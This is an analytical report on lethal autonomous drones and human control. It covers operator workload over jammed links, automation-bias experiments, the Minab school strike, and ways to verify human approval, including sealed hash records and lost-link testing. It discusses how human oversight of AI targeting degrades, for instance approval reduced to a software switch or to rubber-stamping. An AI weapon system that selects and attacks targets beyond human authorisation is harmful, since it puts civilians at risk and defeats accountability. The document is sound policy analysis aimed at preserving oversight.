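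A target at sea may also have civilian ships near it. A missile searching for a warship in empty ocean has little else to detect, but the Taiwan Strait is a busy shipping route. A commander who launches a missile there without a communications link to it needs to know how well its seeker distinguishes warships from merchant ships, and how many merchant ships will be in the area when the seeker switches on.

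## How much does a human decide over a weak link or for many weapons?

Once contact is completely lost, the only human decisions are those made before launch. But many links are weak or intermittent, and the operator can still approve or cancel a strike. How much the operator really decides then depends on what they can see and how long they have to look.

### What the operator sees

A drone on a weak link usually compresses its pictures. Suppose its camera shows a strip of ground 60 metres wide in a picture 640 pixels across. A person half a metre wide takes up about five pixels. If the drone reduces the picture to 160 pixels across, the person takes up only one or two and could be mistaken for a fence post. A rocket launcher eight metres long still takes up about 21 pixels. The operator can recognise the target but may not see the people standing beside it.

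Pictures can also be out of date. An operator watching 20 at once may not notice that one froze half a minute ago.

If the link can't carry pictures, the drone may send only the software's conclusion. In a scenario from The Cove, a commander receives a recommended target with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander can reject the recommendation, but the score alone gives no reason to. The score also doesn't show how many similar civilian vehicles are nearby, so the base-rate problem remains.

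Bad images can mislead software too. According to Pentagon data from 2024 cited by Air Force Times, Maven, the US military's main AI targeting system, correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Newer software is probably better. Software on board a drone uses the original image, while the operator sees a compressed version, so over a weak link the software may be working from a clearer image.

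### The attention budget

Suppose one operator supervises 20 loitering munitions, and each needs one decision every five minutes. The operator has 300 seconds for 20 decisions, or 15 seconds each. If the link works only 40% of the time, the operator has 120 seconds of contact, or six seconds per decision. The operator can keep thinking during an outage, but only with information received before it began.

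These averages assume that requests arrive evenly. If they arrive at random, there is a 63% chance that another will come within 15 seconds of the last. Outages make the problem worse. After three minutes without a link, 12 requests will be waiting, and if the link then returns for two minutes, eight more will arrive in that time.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how long a careful identification takes over a weak drone link. The available figures come from other tasks:

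- Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave people 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly, using three features of its wings and tail. This is much simpler than judging whether a lorry is military and who is near it. Even in practice rounds without a time limit, people were right only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.
- Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target that a system called Lavender recommended in Gaza. The Israeli military rejects the reporting behind this figure, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also think that reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong.
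- The commander in The Cove's scenario has 90 seconds to authorise a strike, including 30 for legal advice.

The table shows how many weapons one operator could supervise at each speed, if each weapon still needs a decision every five minutes.

| Time per decision | Link always works | Link works 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 42 | 17 |
| 20 seconds | 15 | 6 |
| 90 seconds | 3 | 1 |

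An overloaded operator can't reach every request, and the weapon's settings determine what happens to the rest. A weapon that needs approval for each strike (a human in the loop) misses those targets, while one that strikes unless the operator stops it (a human on the loop) attacks them without anyone having examined the requests.

### Do people defer to the software?

An operator with six seconds to decide may accept the software's answer without checking it. Relying on automation more than its accuracy justifies is called automation bias. The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it comes from software, is called algorithm aversion.

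In a study published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After practising, each person classified ten aircraft whose features were partly or completely hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

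People changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to trust it too much. But the study is better evidence of who follows advice than of who trusts it too much, because changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, and people who do little better than guessing have good reason to listen.

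Kahn and colleagues measured the mistakes more directly in May 2025, when they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the survey group about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

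The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the results but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets volunteered for the study, and the public answered three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools.

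The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which probably overstates how much they distrusted it. The cadets' figure is based on 516 rounds, nearly all of the roughly 520 easier rounds with AI advice that 236 cadets would have had. The 45% therefore seems to include people who had no reason to change their answer because it already matched the advice.

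Drone operators may defer to software more than these participants did. Everyone in the experiments gave an answer before seeing the advice, whereas a drone operator may see the software's label first. About half of the advice in the experiments was wrong, and Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. An operator whose software has consistently been right has little reason to study each new picture closely.

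### Mistakes at the console

The two Patriot accidents of 2003 killed three airmen, two in a British Tornado and one in a US Navy jet. Horowitz and Kahn describe a combination of human and machine failures. The automated systems made errors in tracking and identifying aircraft, and the crews' established practice was to default to the automated settings.

A British inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew's training had focused more on recognising threats in general than on false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew had a poorer picture of the airspace. They were close to their weapon and could have held fire, but they had little information that contradicted what the screen showed.

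Distrusting the software can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### The school in Minab

Even with plenty of time, a human decision can be based on bad information. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab. Researchers identified 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). None of the accounts suggests that the missile chose its own target or that jamming played a part.

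The school had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, but the Iranians had fenced it off more than a decade earlier. A US official told Associated Press that an analyst had identified it as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people who developed the target did not know. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that the analyst recorded the change in 2019 in a tool not connected to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody updated the database.

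The Pentagon has not published its findings. A US official said in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*). President Trump said in June that he had not read the Pentagon's report and did not think the United States was responsible.

Lawmakers say the investigating officer submitted an initial report in April and that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has held on to it since (Egypt Independent). They demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The report was still unpublished on 26 November (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

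Accounts differ on AI's role in the strike. O'Connor writes that media reports have attributed it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. But the sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blame human analysts. They say the base was probably on a list of fixed targets that the US had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly used AI for unknown or moving targets. The evidence for outdated data is stronger because it includes several reports and a detailed explanation of how the analyst's note went missing. AI's contribution remains unclear without the official findings.

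The pace of the campaign may have made checking harder. The United States and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Each decision could have taken longer than that, because many people worked in parallel and had prepared many of the targets long before. The military had years to discover the mistake about this building. More time for the final reviewer would have helped only if someone had used it to check newer information, for example by searching the internet or comparing old and new satellite images.

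The Pentagon assured NOTUS that a human is always in the loop, and that may well have been true of this strike. A person watching live video might also have prevented it, since children were waiting in the schoolyard for their parents shortly before the explosions.

### Improving the decision

Training has the most direct experimental support of any remedy, though the West Point study compared two groups without training either. The Patriot inquiry suggests that crews should practise recognising false alarms as well as threats. Exercises over weak links, with frozen pictures and wrong labels, would be closer to the conditions drone operators face.

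Better interfaces could also help. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the best designs make people engage with the software's answer and check it independently, while simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. For a drone, that could mean showing the age of each picture, hiding the software's label until the operator has given an answer, and sending one sharp photograph instead of blurred video. These steps take time, which is a serious problem when there are only six seconds.

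Some targeting experts hope that, before an attack, software will compare military databases with public maps and flag contradictions for a person to review, according to The Decoder. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools to include features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

The Cove suggests requiring a second person to approve the riskier strikes. A second reviewer may notice something the first missed, but will repeat the first's mistake if it came from an error in a database they both rely on. Reviewing every strike twice would require twice as many people or half as many weapons.

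Giving each operator fewer weapons is the simplest way to provide more time. But if a decision takes 90 seconds and the link works 40% of the time, 20 weapons need 20 operators, which removes much of the benefit for an army short of soldiers. Militaries are also using AI to reduce staff. According to Kahn and colleagues, before the Iran war an American army corps used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq War that had needed more than 2,000.

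In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) argues that Western militaries can't keep their current form of human oversight while choosing targets at machine speed. He wants allied governments to agree now on which judgments must remain human. One of the hardest judgments to automate is whether a lawful strike is politically wise, which British targeting doctrine treats separately from whether it is legal.

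Approving targets as a group can save human attention for such judgments. For example, an operator can examine a column of military vehicles in open country once and approve an attack on it by 20 munitions. Even if the link works only 40% of the time, an operator who makes one decision every five minutes has 120 seconds of contact for each. American policy already allows an operator to select a specific target group.

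Approving a group of targets with one decision works best when every member of the group is clearly military and the group stays together. Otherwise, one mistaken approval can cause 20 wrong strikes. The school in Minab stood inside the same outer wall as the Revolutionary Guard base, and the attack hit at least five buildings in the compound. Anyone who approved the compound as a single military site would have approved the school with it.

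## Can anyone verify that a human made the decision?

A promise of a human decision means more if somebody can check it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. Verification is unusually hard with autonomous weapons because human approval can be just a software setting. Two drones can have the same body, camera, computer and code, and differ only in whether they wait for an operator's approval before attacking.

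### When approval is a software setting

Anduril's Altius can run a whole mission by itself, but units reportedly use it with an operator making the final decision, according to Just Security. Anduril gave a similar account in March 2024, promising the defence news site TWZ that a human "maintains custody of key decisions", including the order to strike a target once the system has identified it (*Our First Look At The ALTIUS-700M Loitering Munition Obliterating A Target*, 2024). Onboard software then manages the rest of the attack.

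Four months later, NPR's *He created Oculus headsets as a teenager* (2024) reported that users can program the drones before take-off to find and strike a target without a remote pilot. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said the drones were very hard to detect and stop because they need no guidance from a soldier after launch.

Both accounts can be true if approval depends on how a customer uses the drone. Anduril also has reasons to emphasise autonomy to armies that face jamming and human control to everyone else. The drones may do less by themselves than the company suggests, since Semafor cites a Reuters investigation that found some of them did not perform as well as Anduril claimed. But someone who found the remains of an Altius after an attack probably couldn't tell from its hardware whether an operator had approved the strike.

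The problem also arises when several aircraft operate together. Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Evolves From Military Platforms To Missions* describes software that coordinates them on a mission, and only policy requires a human to approve the use of lethal force.

Gubrud and Altmann, both members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, warned in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that making a semi-autonomous weapon fully autonomous "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch". They considered it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option, and expected states to reject inspections of the software as far too intrusive.

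The CCW experts define lethal autonomous weapons by what they *can* do, so a state wanting to prove that its drone falls outside the definition would have to show that the drone lacks the defining capability. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) adds that no universally accepted standard exists for deciding objectively whether a system is a fully autonomous weapon.

### Who can see what

| Evidence | The military itself | Its legislature and allies | An enemy |
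|---|---|---|---|
| Tests with the link cut | Can test every version of the software | Can ask to attend or see results | Can test only weapons it captures intact |
| Legal reviews | Writes them | May see a summary | Normally sees nothing |
| Engagement logs | Has them, if they survive | Can ask for them | Has only what it recovers |
| Incident reports | Investigates its own attacks | Can demand the findings | Can publish its own, which others may distrust |
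| Wreckage | Often can't reach it | Rarely reach it | Often has it |
| Jammed attacks | May lose sight of the drone | Rarely see them | Can watch the drone, and may control the jammer |

The military has the software and the operator's records, while its enemy often has the wreckage and the best view of the attack. An investigator would usually need evidence from both sides, and countries at war are unlikely to share it.

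### Can a military check itself?

Testers can cut a drone's link at different stages of an attack. If they cut it before the operator chooses a target and the drone still attacks, its software chose the target. If they cut it after the operator chooses a target but before the operator approves the strike, and the drone still attacks, it has done so without approval. Testers can also hide the target for a few seconds, park similar vehicles nearby, or restore the link briefly.

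Even a long series of successful tests leaves some doubt. If a drone locks on to the wrong vehicle in 3% of jammed attacks, 100 independent tests still have about a 5% chance of revealing no error. Over 10,000 such attacks, the same drone would pick the wrong vehicle about 300 times. The results also apply only to the software version and settings tested.

Legal reviews have a similar limitation. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that are party to the protocol to determine, when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The article does not prescribe a method or require states to publish the result. The Pentagon's rules also require legal reviews.

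A legal review that covers the Altius only when an operator approves each strike would not settle whether the drone could lawfully search for targets by itself. Reviewers therefore need to examine every mode a unit could switch on, and what the weapon does in each when its link fails. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering each autonomous system with the current state of its AI model and tying the legal review to that state. After a model update, the register would show that the review was out of date. The register would also have to include the weapon's settings to reveal a change from operator approval to automatic attack.

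A military also has to check whether its operators have real authority over the software. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) compares a hypothetical AI targeting tool with a flight planner. The planner's users can check a route against known figures for fuel, weight and weather. The targeting tool's users must judge uncertain recommendations, notice when the system is outside its expected conditions, and be able to override it. The Pentagon's standard documents for buying software do not clearly cover those demands.

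Testing of operators is also at an early stage. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on military software, calls human control a requirement but "not yet a validated interface". It sets a goal of testing override and abort controls with real operators in 2029–2030. Outside researchers can't run these tests because only defence agencies have access to those operators.

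### Can a legislature or an ally check?

The US Congress requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 and to explain the change, according to the Congressional Research Service. The committees may therefore know more than the public about the overdue update.

The Pentagon must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. When lawmakers were considering this rule, DefenseScoop (2024) wrote that each report would list weapons that had received waivers, were still under review, or had failed to win approval. A later law from the U.S. Congress requires notification of each waiver within 30 days, including the reason for it, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver should last. The Pentagon can put some of this information in classified annexes.

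Congress can use these reports to find out which weapons officials have approved, but not whether anyone approved a particular strike. Some weapons may not appear in them, because the U.S. Department of Defense does not require senior review for semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the United States to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers. The *HALO Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill introduced in June, would require records of target data and operators' actions.

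Legislators can also demand incident reports, but these may arrive slowly. Almost nine months after the school strike in Minab, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

NPR reported Anduril's claim that it sells autonomous weapons to about ten countries. An ally that buys the same weapon as the United States can cut the communications link and see what the weapon does, but this test would not show which settings American units use. Allies that fight together could agree to use the same settings and share logs.

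They could also compare their legal reviews using the same hypothetical attacks. *Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (Puscas, 2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, uses realistic scenarios to examine problems in complying with the law of war. Reviewers could add a lost link to each scenario. If two allies reached different conclusions about the same attack, they would at least know that they meant different things by human control.

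### Can an enemy check?

Wreckage provided the best evidence in the Zaporizhzhia case, but only because Russia had not encrypted the drone's computer. Without the code, investigators could have inferred from the missing antenna that nobody was steering the drone, but not what its software was meant to attack. Finding an antenna would have proved little, since a drone can have a working radio and still choose its own target. Evidence of what the drones can do has likewise not settled whether a human made the decision in the Kargu-2 and V2U cases.

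An enemy can also learn from attacks it has jammed. If drones keep hitting moving vehicles, they probably have onboard guidance, or a link that the jammer does not affect, such as an optical fibre. It is harder to tell whether an operator marked the targets or the drones' software chose them. Suppose the link fails when a drone is two kilometres away, and 30 seconds later a lorry drives out of a barn. If the drone turns and hits the lorry, its software very probably chose the target. But the enemy has to be sure when the link failed, and may not know whether the operator regained contact on another frequency.

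Even a correct finding may not persuade other governments. The victim has a reason to accuse the attacker of using an autonomous weapon, and the attacker has a reason to deny it. Records that neither side could alter after the attack would make such disputes easier to settle.

### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann did not try to prove that a weapon could never act alone. They wanted states to be able to prove, after a suspicious attack, that a person had been in control. Their proposal was meant for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, and would work like this:

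1. The operator's console records the video and data on the screen, the commands it receives, and a view of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. These codes might be on physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work.
2. When the operator orders an attack, the data up to and including that order becomes the main record. A device on the console calculates a "hash" from it, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the video from the hash.
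3. The device stores the hash with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box", because its hardware and software would be open for others to examine.
4. A second glass box, on the weapon, records when the weapon fires. Immediately after the attack, the console sends it the hash and the time of the order. The order must have come first.
5. An international organisation inspects the boxes periodically and downloads the hashes and times. The state keeps the records themselves.
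6. If there is enough evidence of an illegal autonomous attack, the organisation asks for the record. It calculates the hash again and compares it with the one it already has. If they match, nobody has changed the record since the device sealed it.

This would protect most military secrets, because anyone who stole the organisation's database would get only times and meaningless codes. The state could reveal selected details to an inquiry. The device would have to hash each part of a record separately to let inspectors check one part without seeing the rest, because a single hash can only confirm the whole record.

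The hash cannot show that the original record was genuine. A state could stage a video of an operator and hash it. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave a command. Faking one record might be easy, but faking thousands during a war would involve many people, any of whom might reveal it.

A state could also attack with a weapon it never registered, which would leave no hash. Inspectors therefore have to start with strikes and look for the matching records. If 5% of a military's strikes had no human approval, a random sample of 20 strikes would have a 64% chance of including at least one unapproved strike, and a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance. This assumes that inspectors could reach the sites and establish which weapon hit each one, which would be difficult in a war.

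### How jamming weakens the records

Gubrud and Altmann assumed the weapon would be in contact with its console when it attacked. If the weapon's glass box contains the right code, inspectors know the two were linked. If the code is missing, the weapon may have chosen its own target, or the operator may have approved the strike just before jamming cut the link. Sending the code with the order instead of after the attack would help inspectors tell these cases apart.

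Their design also suits a drone that fires a missile and flies home. A loitering munition blows itself up, probably along with its glass box, and anything that survives may land in enemy territory. The console's records survive, but they can't include anything the drone did after its last message.

In the earlier rocket-launcher example, suppose the operator approves the strike when the weapon is three kilometres from the target, and the picture freezes at two kilometres. The console would have a sealed record of the approval, given 100 seconds before impact, and a final picture taken 33 seconds later. Inspectors could confirm that a person chose the launcher and approved the attack. They would not see the tractor arrive or know whether the tracker stayed on the launcher. If the only approval came before launch, the record would be more than eight minutes old at impact and would show only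 that early decision.

The record could be misleading if the link fails in only one direction. If jamming blocks commands but not video, the console may record that the operator cancelled the strike even though the drone never received the order. *Humanwashing* (2026) distinguishes a control loop from an information loop, and argues that placing a human "in the loop" on paper reveals little about actual control. A useful log would therefore record both the buttons the operator pressed and the commands that reached the weapon.

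### Approval without understanding

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that having a person present is different from having a person in control. It cites disputed reports that officers approved targets in Gaza in 20 seconds, mainly by confirming a demographic characteristic. It also cites a 2025 analysis by SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, in support of its view that the gap between the two is mainly institutional. A perfectly sealed record of such an approval would prove that a person agreed, but not that the person understood why the software chose the target.

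Gubrud and Altmann's records would still be more useful than a list of button presses, because they include what the operator saw. Inspectors could see that an operator had six seconds and a blurred photograph to decide with. The proposed treaty would also require commanders to have enough information to judge an attack without relying on software to recognise the target, and to hold fire if they didn't. An operator who accepted a box that software had drawn around an unrecognisable shape would fail this test, even if the record was complete.

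The purpose of a log also affects what it contains. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on drone swarms in crisis management, recommends asking what the swarm keeps doing after it loses its operator, and whether a log is for debugging, training, incident review or evidence. An engineer debugging software may need only error messages, but an investigator also needs the pictures, the operator's actions, the lost-link setting and proof that nobody has edited the file.

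### More recent proposals

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes turning rules of engagement and a commander's intent into rules that software can enforce. For some kinds of attack, several officers would each have a separate check, and all the checks would have to allow the use of force, so that one compromised component could not authorise it. If those checks need a radio link, a jammed drone can't pass them. If software on board applies the officers' rules, the drone can continue, but its log would show several approvals of an attack that none of the officers had seen. The paper leaves the details for lethal autonomous weapons to later work.

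*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) suggests scoring human control on five things: whether the state understands the system, can predict its actions, can override it, has time to intervene, and can audit its decisions afterwards. The proposal is for cyber weapons, but applying it to drones shows a weakness in combining the scores. If all five counted equally, a jammed drone could score zero for override and time to intervene and still get 60% overall, with full marks on the other three. The paper found no published evidence on how to weight the five.

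Cryptography may eventually let a state prove which AI model produced a result without revealing the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a test in which one proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds on a powerful data-centre chip, longer than the entire rocket-launcher flight. A drone's recognition software is probably much smaller, but it processes many pictures during an attack. Such a proof would also not show whether a person had approved the strike.

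### Why nuclear and chemical inspections are easier

Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. There is no such physical difference between a drone that waits for human approval and one that doesn't. Inspectors could compare the drones' software, but a military unit could change the approval setting after the inspectors left.

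Inspectors can also count nuclear and chemical facilities. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the START I nuclear treaty involved hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states have declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. Small drones, by contrast, come from many ordinary workshops, and a state could promise to use its drones differently while keeping all of them.

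Even strong inspection powers need political support. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections" of suspected violations but that no state had used them. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, and states have violated it.

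Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, even though neither ban has compliance measures. But a drone that can attack through jamming is probably much more valuable to an army than either of those weapons, so a state would have a stronger reason to cheat on a ban.

### What partial verification could achieve

Verification can discourage cheating without catching every violation. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that records, routine inspections and national intelligence together should reveal any programme large enough to be a serious strategic threat. In their 2013 proposal, they also expected powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive testing, which is hard to hide.

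The cheap computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones and the small team of programmers that Anthropic banned now weaken that argument. Small programmes may escape notice until someone uses the weapons. Using thousands of weapons would be harder to hide because they would leave wreckage and witnesses.

Fujimoto and Benz suggest that countries may not be ready for AI arms control and could begin with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. A military could invite foreign observers to a test in which it cuts a drone's link, or explain how it investigates mistakes. It could also publish its lost-link policy, although commanders may not want to tell the enemy when jamming will stop an attack.

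The wording of that policy would determine how much outsiders could check. If a military promised that its drones would abandon every attack when they lost contact, an enemy could disprove this by recording a drone that kept attacking after its link failed. If the military promised only that jammed drones would not choose new targets, the enemy would also need to know which targets the operator had chosen. If it promised only appropriate human judgment before launch, the evidence would be almost entirely in the military's own files.

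## Do the promises hold under military competition and in war?

An army can rarely tell whether its enemy's drones wait for human approval, so it has to plan for the possibility that they don't. Jamming adds to the pressure to let its own weapons attack without approval. If a weapon abandons its attack whenever it loses its link to its operator, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer. The more the enemy jams, the more attacks the army must give up to keep its promise of a human decision.

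The more links an enemy cuts, the more hits an army gives up by keeping its promise of a human decision. Suppose the army launches 100 drones, and a drone that continues without its link hits the right target 60% of the time. If the enemy cuts ten links before the operators have approved a strike, the army gives up six hits by abandoning those attacks. If the enemy cuts 80, the army gives up 48.

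Better links limit the number of hits lost. At the prices Militarnyi reported in early 2026, the fibre for a 35-kilometre flight costs about $700, so fitting it to all 100 drones would cost $70,000. If fibre-optic drones also hit 60% of the time, the army would spend roughly $1,500 for each of the 48 hits it would otherwise lose. Many armies could afford this if they could get enough fibre. No cable reaches across the Taiwan Strait, so the army would have to rely on satellites there or accept the lost hits.

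### Why each side fears the other will go first

The table shows a simple version of the choice facing two armies that jam each other. An army that lets its drones attack without a link gains 4 points from extra hits and loses 1 point through mistakes, while its enemy loses 5 points. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

| | Army B keeps the promise | Army B drops it |
|---|---|---|
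| **Army A keeps the promise** | A 0, B 0 | A −5, B 3 |
| **Army A drops it** | A 3, B −5 | A −2, B −2 |

Army A does better by dropping the promise whatever Army B does. It gets 3 instead of 0 if Army B keeps the promise, and −2 instead of −5 if Army B drops it. The same is true for Army B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both armies drop the promise and end up with −2, although both would have had 0 if they had kept it.

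The result depends on how many points an army loses through mistakes. If it loses more than 4, it does better by keeping the promise even if its enemy doesn't. The loss may be smaller for an army that drops the promise second, because allies would probably forgive it more easily for copying its enemy. Suppose mistakes lose 5 points for the first army to drop the promise and 3 for the second. Neither army then gains by dropping it first, but each gains by dropping it once the other has. The promise holds only while each army believes the other is keeping it, so a false suspicion could end it.

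The United States was under competitive pressure of this kind before the current dispute. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) described a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles by 2026 to keep pace with China. Officials insisted that humans would always be in control, but experts expected faster computers and drone swarms to reduce people to supervisors.

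The model leaves out the options between keeping the promise and dropping it. For example, an army can let a jammed drone continue to a launcher its operator has marked but forbid it to look for another. Most of the drones that finish attacks without a link in Ukraine appear to work this way. Competition may therefore weaken a promise before breaking it, especially one as flexible as "appropriate levels of human judgment". A government under pressure can keep that wording and decide that a human decision made earlier is now appropriate.

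### Reasons for restraint

Armies have selfish reasons to keep people involved, and the most immediate is friendly fire. Near a front line, a drone that searches for lorries may find its own side's lorries first. Russia and Ukraine also both use Soviet-designed tanks, so a tank's shape is a poor guide to which side it belongs to. Even an army that cares little about enemy civilians has a reason to avoid these mistakes, because it loses its own vehicles.

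When communications are cut, commanders also lose the ability to call off an attack. If a government agrees to a ceasefire at noon, a munition that began a two-hour search at 11:30 could still attack at 13:25. A commander may also want to spare a bridge because the army has since decided to cross it. Better recognition software would not solve either problem, because the munition would be attacking what it was sent to attack.

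Unreliable recognition gives commanders a further reason to hold back, though this reason should weaken as software improves. ARI, a Washington advocacy group, accepts in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that autonomous attacks have many military advantages, but is concerned that militaries are using modern AI in a much wider range of situations than older, more limited autonomous weapons had to handle. It wants Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement, which it argues is necessary to keep the military effective. An advocate of regulation has an obvious incentive to present it as good for the military, but Horowitz, who wants faster adoption, has much the same concern about autonomous tanks.

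Mistakes can also widen a war. If a missile whose communications had been jammed hit a neutral country's ship in the Taiwan Strait, that country would have to decide whether someone had ordered the attack. The attacker might not know what had happened, because the missile could not have sent back images. Even brief confusion between nuclear powers could be dangerous.

Allies can punish a government that drops its promise by withholding the weapons, intelligence and bases they supply. This threat matters more to Ukraine, which depends on foreign support, than to Russia. It may restrain the United States less than it restrains smaller countries, although American forces in the Pacific need bases in Japan and elsewhere.

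How much these reasons count depends on how the war is going. An army that can wait has little to gain from letting weapons attack while they are out of contact with their operators. But if it expects to lose a town in the next hour, it may accept friendly fire and angry allies as the lesser danger.

### What happened to the limits on submarines

Navies faced a similar problem in the Second World War. The London Protocol of 1936 required submarines to follow the same rules as surface warships when attacking merchant ships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was suitable and land or another vessel was near enough. Nearly 50 states had accepted the rule by 1939, including Britain, Germany,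 Japan and the United States.

A submarine that surfaced to give a warning gave up its main protection, concealment. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, so a German captain who obeyed the protocol risked being shelled or having warships arrive. Britain had understandable reasons for these measures, but they made the rule riskier to obey, much as jamming makes it riskier to wait for an operator. Germany abandoned the limits in stages during the first year of the war.

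On 7 December 1941, hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the United States abandoned its promised limits on submarine warfare. Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, ordered "unrestricted air and submarine warfare" against Japan. Germany's use of unrestricted submarine warfare had helped bring the United States into the First World War. American submarines went on to sink more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost.

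After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the protocol. But the judges did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because Britain had ordered its forces to sink ships on sight in one area and the United States had fought an unrestricted submarine war in the Pacific. The rule remained law, although it had not protected most of the crews it was written for.

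The comparison supports the argument about competition, since a clear and binding rule failed once obeying it became dangerous. But the two cases differ in important ways, so a vague policy on drones is not necessarily even less likely to survive.

The protocol ruled out the submarine's most effective way of attacking trade. A rule that jammed drones must not choose new targets affects only some attacks, and an army can often stay in contact with its drones through a fibre-optic cable or a relay. American submarines also hunted mainly in waters where most merchant ships were Japanese, so dropping the protocol put few friendly ships at risk. Drones often search close to their own side's troops, which gives an army more reason to limit them.

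Stark's order for unrestricted submarine warfare removed a protection for merchant crews, but a captain still looked through the periscope, chose the ship and fired. When a drone selects its own target, no person makes that choice. An army can also hand the choice to the drone without an order as visible as Stark's, because a technician can alter a lost-link setting and few people need to know.

Other wartime limits lasted longer. The main armies in Europe held large stocks of poison gas throughout the Second World War but did not use it on the battlefield. Gas was awkward to use, could drift back over the army that released it, and invited retaliation in kind. A drone that can attack while its communications are jammed shares some of those drawbacks, but it is much more useful than gas.

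### "Any lawful use" and the Anthropic dispute

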